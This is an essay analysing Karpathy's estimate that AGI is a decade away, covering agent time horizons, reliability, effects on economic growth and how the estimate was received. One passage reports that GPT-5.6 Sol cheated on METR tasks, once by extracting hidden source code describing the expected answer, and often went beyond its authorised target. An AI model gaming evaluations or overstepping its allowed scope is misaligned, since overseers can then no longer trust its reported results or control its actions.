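| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min, later corrected to about 12 h | 1 h 3 min, before the correction |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h to more than 270 h | none published |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | none published |

In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) recorded both scores for GPT-5, which had come out two months before the interview. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the 50% horizon grew about 17-fold in little more than a year. METR had meanwhile added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the first and last rows are not strictly comparable.

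This was faster than an informed forecaster had expected. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so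 the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate.

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is wide for a different reason, because its result depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting such attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours and counting them as successes gave more than 270. An employer would probably rather have an agent that fails openly than one that only appears to succeed. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reduced a related fault, which was going beyond the authorised target. In OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol, without its production safeguards, did this 48%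 of the time and Astra 0%.

Even METR's stricter threshold is below Karpathy's first nine, which is 90%. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. To be 95% confident that a system works at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, and for 99.9% about 3,000. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but that is an extrapolation.

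### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a time horizon ten times as long would mean a tenth as many failures per minute, which is one more nine of reliability. Ten-fold growth takes 3.3 doublings. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so each nine would have taken nearly two years, about the same as at Tesla. At 3.6 months per doubling, each nine would take one year, and three nines would take three years.

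The published results do not fit a constant failure rate, which would make an agent's 50% horizon 3.1 times its 80% horizon. GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long, and on METR's first estimates Opus 4.6's was almost 14 times as long. Most of the progress between these two models came in tasks that the agent completes about half the time, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 2.5.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found another departure from a constant failure rate. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. With a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeded at 98% of the two-minute tasks would succeed at only 74% of the 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did rise with length, so extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was much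 easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are ten-fold gains.

OpenAI's records of real work allow a similar check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, considerably less than the 35% agents achieved. However, researchers may have delegated only those long tasks that suited an agent, and changes in what they delegated could also account for some of the improvement since March.

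Repeated attempts at the same task help explain these results. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures therefore came from something about the task that the agent could not handle rather than from occasional slips. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from tasks that happen to suit the agent, so its success rate falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

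This undermines the calculation that treats steps as independent, but it is consistent with another of Karpathy's remarks, that products run into "pockets of behavior that need patching". An agent with such pockets is easier to use than one that fails at random, because people can learn what not to give it. But it is harder to replace an employee with such an agent, because running it again will not help with a task it always fails.

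### Reliability on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR's manual reviews found faults that automatic tests missed. The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work appears to be very large at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, while Naam's ratios implied a horizon for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. When he compared benchmark and real-work estimates for the same models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long.

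These ratios probably exaggerate the agents' weakness. An 80% threshold is hard to meet when tasks come from ordinary work, because some are impossible or badly described. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. His benchmark figure was also converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly. But the success rates of 46% and 35% without help come from OpenAI's own work, and both are far below one nine (90%).

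The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Models also showed weak judgment when they had to design new tests of AI, a task in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

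The closest test of Karpathy's standard came from the research institute Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work and compared the results with what Epoch would expect of an employee. None of the models met that standard, including the two strongest public models of November 2026. Epoch is only one employer with a specialised line of work, but Karpathy had asked whether Patel would rather give this kind of task to an agent.

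### Using a computer

Karpathy also complained that agents "can't do computer use", meaning they could not operate ordinary programs through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Much office software can't practically be operated any other way. Mowshowitz agreed that, outside coding, such details were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence. He thought people could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work.

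OSWorld, the usual benchmark, gives an agent tasks in real desktop programs and checks the computer's final state. Human testers completed about 72% of the tasks. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so Karpathy's "can't" was already too strong for short, well-defined tasks when he said it.

By late 2026 developers were using a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Astra's score is almost the same as the human score on the original benchmark, but the tasks are different, so this does not show that Astra had matched people. For an employer waiting for the result, the time saved matters as much as the higher score. Computer use had changed from a missing ability into another reliability problem, since Astra still failed more than a quarter of the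 tasks and agents had not yet reached 90%, the first nine.

### Driverless cars and their hidden helpers

When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy answered that it was still unfinished. In his view it began in the 1980s and will end only when people no longer need a driving licence. The comparison depends heavily on the dates chosen. Six years passed between his ride in 2014 and Waymo's public service in 2020, but 39 passed between the truck in 1986 and the interview, with the end still not in sight. Karpathy's standard for agents, that many employers would choose one over an intern, is less demanding than the end of driving licences and closer to a taxi service that works in several cities.

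Karpathy called the existing deployments "pretty minimal". Waymo had roughly 2,000 cars in five American metropolitan areas at the time, or about one in every 140,000 of the country's 280 million registered vehicles. He attributed the small numbers to cost, since Waymo had to pay for the cars, their many sensors and their upkeep, and he expected Tesla's cheaper approach to spread further. If he was right about the cost, the size of the fleet is weak evidence of how well the cars drive, and cost would slow agents much less because software is cheap to copy.

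Karpathy also suspected that the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive. Remote workers help the cars, so "we haven't actually removed the person" but moved them out of sight. He admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system worked. Waymo says that its cars send questions to staff when a situation is unclear, but that the software continues to do the driving. The labour saved depends on how many cars each worker can help. One worker per car would save almost none, while one for every 20 cars would save 95%.

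Agents work under a similar arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI had still needed at least one human intervention. By October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day. A researcher who occasionally steps in to help four agents can get much more done than one working alone, long before any of those agents is reliable enough to be left unsupervised.

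## Whether AGI would raise economic growth

Karpathy expected people to supervise imperfect agents in one occupation after another, and he thought the change would be too gradual to alter the economy's growth rate. Patel asked whether AI would keep the economy growing at 2% a year, as the internet had, and Karpathy agreed that growth would stay "in the same pattern". Patel expected growth to rise sharply once AGI existed, and mentioned a rate of 20%.

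After ten years of 2% annual growth, an economy is 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times its starting size. At 20%, it is 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 times its starting size, which would take 92 years to reach at 2%.

### Computers in the growth figures

Karpathy had once expected to see the effect of AI in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. He then looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones and could not find those either, though he considered both technologies transformative. He pointed out that the first iPhone had no App Store, and argued that new devices improve and spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same exponential growth curve. He expected the same of AI because he regarded it as a continuation of computing.

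A constant growth rate does not mean that computers contributed nothing. Growth might have slowed without them. If so, each new technology makes up for the fading effect of earlier ones, and AI would be the next to do so. But the claim that computers are invisible in the statistics is too strong. Syverson (2026) calls the computer, like electricity and the combustion engine, a general purpose technology, one with uses in every kind of production, and writes that past technologies of this kind sped up productivity growth. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives figures for American businesses that cover the computer boom.

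| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to better technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The last column shows growth in total factor productivity, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of extra equipment, a more skilled workforce and heavier use of existing resources. Nine years of growth at 3.3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 17% higher. The boom then faded, so Karpathy's premise is more accurate for half a century of computing than for any single decade.

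### Call centres, radiologists and the autonomy slider

Karpathy also doubted that AI would arrive as a complete worker. He applied to whole occupations his idea of an autonomy slider, which describes how much of a program a coder hands to a model. Call-centre work was his example of a job that AI should take over early. An employee talks to one customer for a few minutes, changes some database entries, and then does much the same again. The work is entirely digital and requires little knowledge of the rest of the company.

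Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would each supervise a team of perhaps five AIs. If a company replaced its staff, he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because it might have to rehire some of them. Radiology was his example of a job that is harder to automate than it looks. Software is very good at recognising what is in a medical image, but a radiologist's job is "messy" and includes dealing with patients.

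Patel suggested that when AI does 99% of a job, whoever does the last 1% becomes extremely valuable, so wages might rise until AI does that too and then collapse. Mowshowitz replied that this happens only where qualified people are scarce, as in radiology. If almost anyone can do the remaining task, pay for it may fall much earlier.

The last 1% matters for growth as well as for wages. As long as people handle some of the calls, the company has to hire more people to expand. Once AI handles every call, the company can expand by running more copies of the software.

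### AI as extra workers

Patel considered AI that could fully replace a person, rather than coding tools, and he thought it differed from every earlier technology "because it's labor itself". He said that start-up founders are always short of talented people, and that nobody has to plan how an experienced immigrant will fit into the economy. He imagined billions of AIs similarly finding work, founding companies and inventing things without such planning.

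Extra workers add less output if they have no extra equipment to use. In a standard textbook model, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Ten times as many workers with the same capital would produce only 4.6 times as much. But AI workers run on chips, which are capital, so an economy could use its extra output to build more workers as well as more machines. If both increase tenfold, so does output. Investment cannot increase the human population in this way, which is why Patel's distinction between labour and ordinary tools is important.

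Karpathy answered that computers had already replaced labour, because many jobs once consisted of processing information by hand, and that self-driving cars were doing so now. He said both had been "business as usual". Self-driving is weak evidence for this, because it is still used too little to show up in GDP, however large its eventual effect. Mowshowitz estimated that Americans take about 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week, of which Waymo provided 250,000 in April 2025, or 0.25%.

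### The Industrial Revolution and Shenzhen

Patel offered two precedents for much faster growth. One was the Industrial Revolution, when by his figures growth rose from 0.2% a year to 2%. Karpathy was a little suspicious of this because earlier records are poor. But growth must have accelerated at some point, because an economy that grows by 2% a year for a thousand years becomes about 400 million times as large. The world had roughly 800 million people in 1770, so if it had grown at that rate since 770, the economy of 770 could have supported only about two people at the same standard of living. Better records might change estimates of when growth accelerated and how suddenly.

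Karpathy objected more generally that Patel was presupposing "some discrete jump" without historical precedent. Patel replied that nobody examining 1770 or 1870 closely would have found one magical invention, but progress still became much faster. He expected AI to have a similar effect, which does not require a single moment of change.

Patel's other precedent was places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many capable workers and little capital, and grew by 10% or more a year for decades. Khire points out that these cities were catching up, so they could adopt technology and attract capital that already existed elsewhere, whereas a world with AGI would have to invent and build what its new workers needed. Khire also notes that every copy of an AI costs money to run, and that copies that think alike would soon have fewer new ideas. The precedent shows how quickly an economy can put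 a large workforce to use when technology and capital are available from elsewhere, but growth at the frontier of technology might be slower.

Karpathy said he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", and ended the exchange by saying he understood Patel's view but did not feel it intuitively. Patel reposted the exchange in June 2026, and someone asked whether Karpathy still held his position. Karpathy's enthusiasm for the new coding agents does not show whether he did, because he had always expected agents to improve a great deal without changing the growth rate.

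### Whether Karpathy was describing AGI

Mowshowitz was baffled by the claim that a system able to do any economically valuable task would leave growth at 2%. He accused Karpathy of partly denying the premise of AGI and partly ignoring what follows from it. He argued that a superintelligence would disrupt the trend even if it did nothing except design a cheap fusion power plant.

Karpathy's words support the charge. When Patel asked about a true AGI, Karpathy rejected the idea of "God in a box" and predicted a system that would do some things and fail at others. That is a reasonable forecast of AI for many years, but such a system is not AGI by his definition. His argument is therefore about the period before AGI, when people still do part of every job.

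Mowshowitz also complained that Karpathy wanted both unchanged growth and an exponential that gets "extremely vertical". The two are compatible, since even 2% exponential growth eventually looks steep. Life could become very strange without much change in measured growth. When AI makes one kind of work far cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever remains expensive, and slow-growing activities come to dominate GDP. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and aleximas mentions it in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* as one reason large gains on single tasks may not show up in the economy as a whole. Karpathy did not make this argument, but it is better than his argument that the iPhone is not visible in GDP figures.

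A simple calculation shows how much it limits growth. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of all work at no cost, displaced workers do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, and the economy still needs both kinds of work in the same proportions. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), the same formula as for the speed of partly automated research.

| Share of work AI takes over | Rise in output | Extra growth per year if this takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
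|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 times | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 45% | 1.82 times | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 10 times | 26 points | 8.0 points |

The top row uses the midpoint of Karpathy's guess that 10% to 20% of the economy is purely digital knowledge work. The middle row uses Mowshowitz's rough estimate of how much economic value AI might provide while people still do part of each job. Running costs and retraining would reduce these gains, and new inventions would increase them.

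Even with Karpathy's low guess, growth would rise from 2% to about 3.6% if the change took ten years. If it took 30 years, the increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. His claim therefore depends on AI spreading slowly, or on other sources of growth weakening in the meantime. Patel's 20% growth requires either the automation of almost everything within a decade or an AI workforce that keeps growing and inventing.

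### When AGI arrives and what it does

The interview conflates when AGI will arrive with how it will affect growth, but an opinion about one does not determine an opinion about the other. Karpathy expected AGI to take ten years and to leave growth unchanged. In 2025, Patel also thought AGI was not imminent, but he expected it to transform growth when it came. His timeline had shortened by November 2026, but his argument about labour does not depend on the date.

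The interview slightly lengthened Khire's timelines, but Khire thought Karpathy was wrong about growth after AGI, without being convinced that it would reach 20%. Someone could also expect AGI within three years and growth to stay near 2% long afterwards, because of a shortage of chips, restrictive laws or the slow automation of physical work. Mowshowitz objected to inferring that "life will stay mostly normal" from "AGI will take ten years and arrive gradually", since a slow transition can lead to the same outcome as a fast one.

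### What the 2026 figures show

American growth in late 2026 was well above 2%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), gives an annual rate of 4.3% for the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The bureau's initial estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, and it varies a lot between quarters. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. According to Li, GDP grew by 2.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, almost exactly the rate Karpathy had in mind.

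Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1% over the whole year.

Part of the growth came from building data centres, which is different from AI doing people's work. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom, and found that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices brought this to 0.6%. Furman believed that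 AI was also starting to raise productivity, but called the signs "debatable and not large".

The increase in productivity since 2023 has other explanations too. Li attributes 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points to investment and heavier use of existing resources, and finds that better technology contributed little more than it did before 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small and that most of the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest agents.

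The signs are stronger in particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010 and 2.2% across the whole economy that year. But the sector accounts for only roughly 7% of output, since it employs 1.8% of workers and each produces about four times as much as the average worker. Its extra six points of growth would therefore add at most about 0.4 points to overall growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) likewise finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national increase.

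Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI adoption was "widespread but shallow". Measured productivity gains were smaller than those the executives reported. Economists disagree about what will happen as use deepens. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who found it hard to see very large gains from current models, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees potential for massive ones.

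The statistics may not settle even this narrower disagreement for years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the economy has moved into a period of high productivity growth, like that of the late 1990s. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the model's estimates were similarly inconclusive about the computer boom, which was already under way.

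A second boom of that size would count against Karpathy's claim that growth stays in the same pattern, but growth would still be far below 20%. Patel's prediction was about AI that could replace a worker completely, and no such system was available to employers in 2026.

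## How the estimate was received and why ten years sounded pessimistic

On 21 October 2025, four days after the interview came out, Fortune asked in a headline whether Karpathy had just popped the AI bubble. In the article, Roytburg wrote that Karpathy had sent shockwaves through the tech world. Many investors, journalists and critics of AI took the estimate as bad news, although expecting machines to do any economically valuable task within ten years is extremely optimistic by most standards, including Karpathy's own.

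### The first week

Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs the prediction-market aggregator TradeFox, wrote on X that if this interview did not pop the bubble, nothing would. Roytburg also quoted John Coogan, host of the technology show TBPN, who thought the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". In a longer passage that Mowshowitz reproduced, Coogan, partly joking, advised selling AI shares and investing in "food, water, shelter, and guns", saying that even the steam engine was overrated. He then conceded that things were not that bad and noted that Altman had suggested about the same date a year earlier.

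The stock market hardly reacted. According to TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025), an automated summary of Coogan's show, Amazon's shares rose 1.3% and Oracle's fell nearly 5%. Mowshowitz gave 1.6% for Amazon and found it funny that the shares rose while the company's cloud service was down. He also quoted Danielle Fong, who said that Nvidia was "barely sweating" and that "narrative bubbles pop more easily than market bubbles". Oracle's fall could reflect a loss of faith in AI, because the company had bet heavily on OpenAI's growth, but shares can fall that much in a day for many reasons.

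At the end of the week, Weber and Renbarger (2025) called his comments "a bucket of cold water for the industry" in *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*. TBPN Digest reports that none of the major labs he was contradicting publicly disputed the interview. The labs may have agreed with him, or they may not have wanted to draw more attention to the interview.

### An ally for the sceptics

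Gary Marcus had argued for almost 30 years that neural networks fail on problems unlike their training data. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) counted the interview as the fourth of five recent blows to language models. The others were papers on the limits of reasoning models, a late and disappointing GPT-5, Sutton's criticism, and a rebuke from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about mathematics. Miessler noticed many people concluding that Marcus had been right and that everyone who expected AGI within a few years had lost.

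Karpathy agreed with Marcus that AGI was not imminent. But Marcus added in his full headline that language models are "not the royal road" to it, whereas Karpathy expected engineers to keep training large networks in much the same way and to reach AGI by fixing one weakness after another. Karpathy still wanted several more major changes to training methods, so he and Marcus agreed that making the models of 2025 bigger would not be enough.

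Weber and Renbarger distinguished Karpathy from Marcus and Ed Zitron, another prominent critic, because Marcus and Zitron believe fundamental limits will stop generative AI from improving much further. The newsletter Understanding AI did the same. Its writer had just appeared on a panel with Marcus at a Berkeley conference full of people who expected AGI soon, and found himself "nodding along" to Karpathy, who seemed frustrated with both extremes. Zitron expected OpenAI to collapse within a few years because it could not earn enough to cover its computing costs. Karpathy, by contrast, told Patel that he did not know of any overbuilding of data centres, and that "we're going to be able to gobble up what is being built". Critics who quoted him against the AI companies seldom share that view.

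### "5-10X pessimistic"

Karpathy tried to correct the impression on 18 October, the day after the interview. He wrote on X that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read on Twitter, but still quite optimistic compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Roytburg quoted another remark from X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

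Karpathy was arguing against the expectation that AGI would arrive within one to two years, a range that comes from dividing his ten years by ten and by five. He had also replaced the "year of agents," a slogan that annoyed him, with a decade, which implies a similar ratio. His estimate seemed eight or nine years late to people who expected AGI in one or two years, but decades early to those who expected it in the second half of the century or never.

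Mowshowitz did the same division and concluded that "those house parties must be crazy". Most of the people he followed expected AGI in four to ten years. Karpathy's ten years was at most 2.5 times as long as those estimates, and it matched the longest of them.

In the same follow-up, as Weber and Renbarger reported, Karpathy said he wanted to work with language models in an "intermediate world" that used the strengths of both. He thought the industry already "lives in a future" where autonomous systems write all the code and people are useless. This complaint was about the tools companies were building in 2025, and he could have made it even if he had expected AGI in five years.

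### What others expected in 2025

An expectation of one to two years could have come from published forecasts. Roytburg compared Karpathy's estimate with statements by Musk, Amodei and Altman. FutureSearch collected the latest views of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and of the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, who was also involved in it. Where the table gives a median, the forecaster thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after that date.

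| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival | Years after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2025 | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | 0 to 1 |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | up to 2 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2025 | AGI | 2029 (median) | 3 to 4 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | July 2025 | AI able to do over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 | about 2029 (median) | about 4 |
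| Sam Altman | 2025 | AI smarter than any human in any specialty | by 2030 | up to 5 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2025 | AGI | about 2032 (median) | 6 to 7 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that could replace an employee; also AGI | about 2035 | 10 |

These forecasts concern different milestones. Jurkovic's leaves out physical work, which Karpathy's definition of AGI formally includes, and FutureSearch warned that it was not always clear which event *AI 2027* was forecasting. Still, only Musk and Amodei gave dates that match those heard at the house parties. Karpathy's wait was about 1.5 times as long as Lifland's and somewhat less than three times as long as Kokotajlo's. He was therefore five to ten times as pessimistic as some company leaders, but the gap between him and professional AI forecasters was smaller.

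The title *AI 2027* probably made the gap between Karpathy's estimate and other forecasts seem larger. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. Lifland gave AGI a 15% to 20% chance of arriving by 2027, but his median was about 2032. Many readers had already taken the scenario as a prediction of AGI in 2027 when Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarifying note to their website in November 2025.

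Some people who took short timelines seriously also distrusted the earliest dates. Anthropic officially expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of this at around 6%, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

AI researchers in general were much more cautious than anyone in the table. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Karpathy expected AI to do every job 19 years earlier. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years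 after the survey, which shows that cautious experts can be as wrong as optimistic ones. However, we can't infer from that result when AGI will arrive, because a mathematical proof is far easier to check than most office work.

In a blog post of 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and four thousand is September 2035. Coogan and Mowshowitz both took the phrase to mean about ten years. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than AGI, so on that reading Altman was only slightly more optimistic than Karpathy.

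TBPN Digest claims that investors cheered Altman's post, and attributes the difference in reception to how Altman and Karpathy presented the number. Altman was raising money and offered it as a promise. Mowshowitz preferred Altman's tone, but did so because he thought Altman had treated ten years as very little time, while people who quoted Karpathy treated it as plenty of time.

### Replies from people with shorter timelines

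Mowshowitz gave the fullest reply. He considered a decade an eternity for useful agents but less strange for AGI, and thought Karpathy was entitled to push back against the fastest timelines. He wrote that anyone who had expected AGI very soon should have become less confident over the previous six months, but he did not think they had made an obvious mistake, given what they knew at the time of their forecasts.

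Miessler accepted everything Karpathy had said about language models but denied that it mattered. He expected companies to replace office workers with systems that combine a model with other components, such as instructions, stored documents, tools and checks. His example was Claude Code. He loosely guessed that at launch it helped programmers five times as much as the underlying models did by themselves, and he said it had become far better in less than ten months, mainly because the software around the model had improved. If a context window is too small for all of a company's documents, engineers can build something that finds the right ones.

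Miessler also argued that the standard AI has to meet is not rising. For companies to replace workers, AI only has to match the less competent half of them, and he said those people had not improved at all since ChatGPT came out. He therefore predicted that AGI, which he defined as an AI system that companies actually use in place of knowledge workers, would arrive before 2028.

Karpathy had based his complaints on Claude Code and Codex, which are systems in exactly this sense, so the argument about systems is weaker against him than it looks. Miessler's lower standard is more important, because an agent that only has to beat a careless employee can have several of the faults Karpathy listed and still get the job. But even a careless employee remembers last week and notices when a task has changed. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test, no model did the institute's work as well as the institute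 would expect of an employee, though Miessler's deadline was still a year away.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch liked Karpathy's position between the doomers and the sceptics, but said his own timeline was closer to those heard at house parties than to Karpathy's or to the FutureSearch median. He compared Karpathy's view with those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic, which dated from between June and August, before Karpathy made his claim.

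A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's review helps explain why Kokotajlo and Karpathy disagreed. According to the comment, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a major breakthrough, such as models that learn continuously, at perhaps 8% a year. Such a breakthrough would lead to superhuman coders within another year or two. At 8% a year, the chance of at least one breakthrough reaches one half after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.92 = 8.3 years.

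Adding a year or two gives nine or ten years, almost exactly Karpathy's number. But Kokotajlo's median was only four years away, so he must have thought existing methods might well be enough. If the comment reports him accurately, he and Karpathy disagreed about whether capable agents need a breakthrough, but perhaps not much about how often breakthroughs happen.

Others objected to how people were using the estimate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted people to accept that much current AI output is slop and much of the marketing is false, but also that AI may transform the world within five to 20 years and requires major policy action now. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position of people who oppose hype. He thought a decade might not be long enough to prepare.

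Mowshowitz saw the same habit in government. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who had recommended the interview, also said that AGI was far off. In Mowshowitz's experience, people who say this turn out to mean about ten years when pressed. A new power station or a change to how schools train their pupils can easily take that long. Whether ten years is a long time depends on what has to be done in that time, which can't be learned from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

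### Why people heard bad news

The estimate sounded pessimistic partly because of the title Patel chose, *AGI is still a decade away*, in which "still" suggests either that AGI is late or that the date keeps receding. Coogan wrote that people always say ten years about big technological shifts, such as space travel, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. One of Marcus's readers took the phrase to mean that nobody knew what AGI was, how to make it or when it would come. Karpathy did mean a date, and in the transcript that Patel published, he calls the remaining problems "surmountable" just before he gives his estimate. But he attached no range or probability to the estimate, which made it easier to mistake for a figure of speech.

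Expectations had also been falling for months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that by August agents might complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50% success rate. At that success rate, GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours. METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up by about half, but it still disappointed people because they had expected more.

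Forecasters also lengthened their timelines. Over the summer, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2029, and Jurkovic's from about three years away to four. In June, Patel wrote in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models for his own production work, and that this had lengthened his timelines. He was therefore already inclined to agree with Karpathy about the models' weaknesses when he interviewed him.

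A July study from MIT's NANDA initiative had added to the pessimism by finding that 95% of companies that tried AI saw little or no return. Marcus cited it in the New York Times. Understanding AI reexamined the study and found that the 95% applied to custom-built business tools, while pilots that used general products such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. By then people were commonly citing the statistic as evidence that AI did not work, and Karpathy's estimate seemed like confirmation from an insider.

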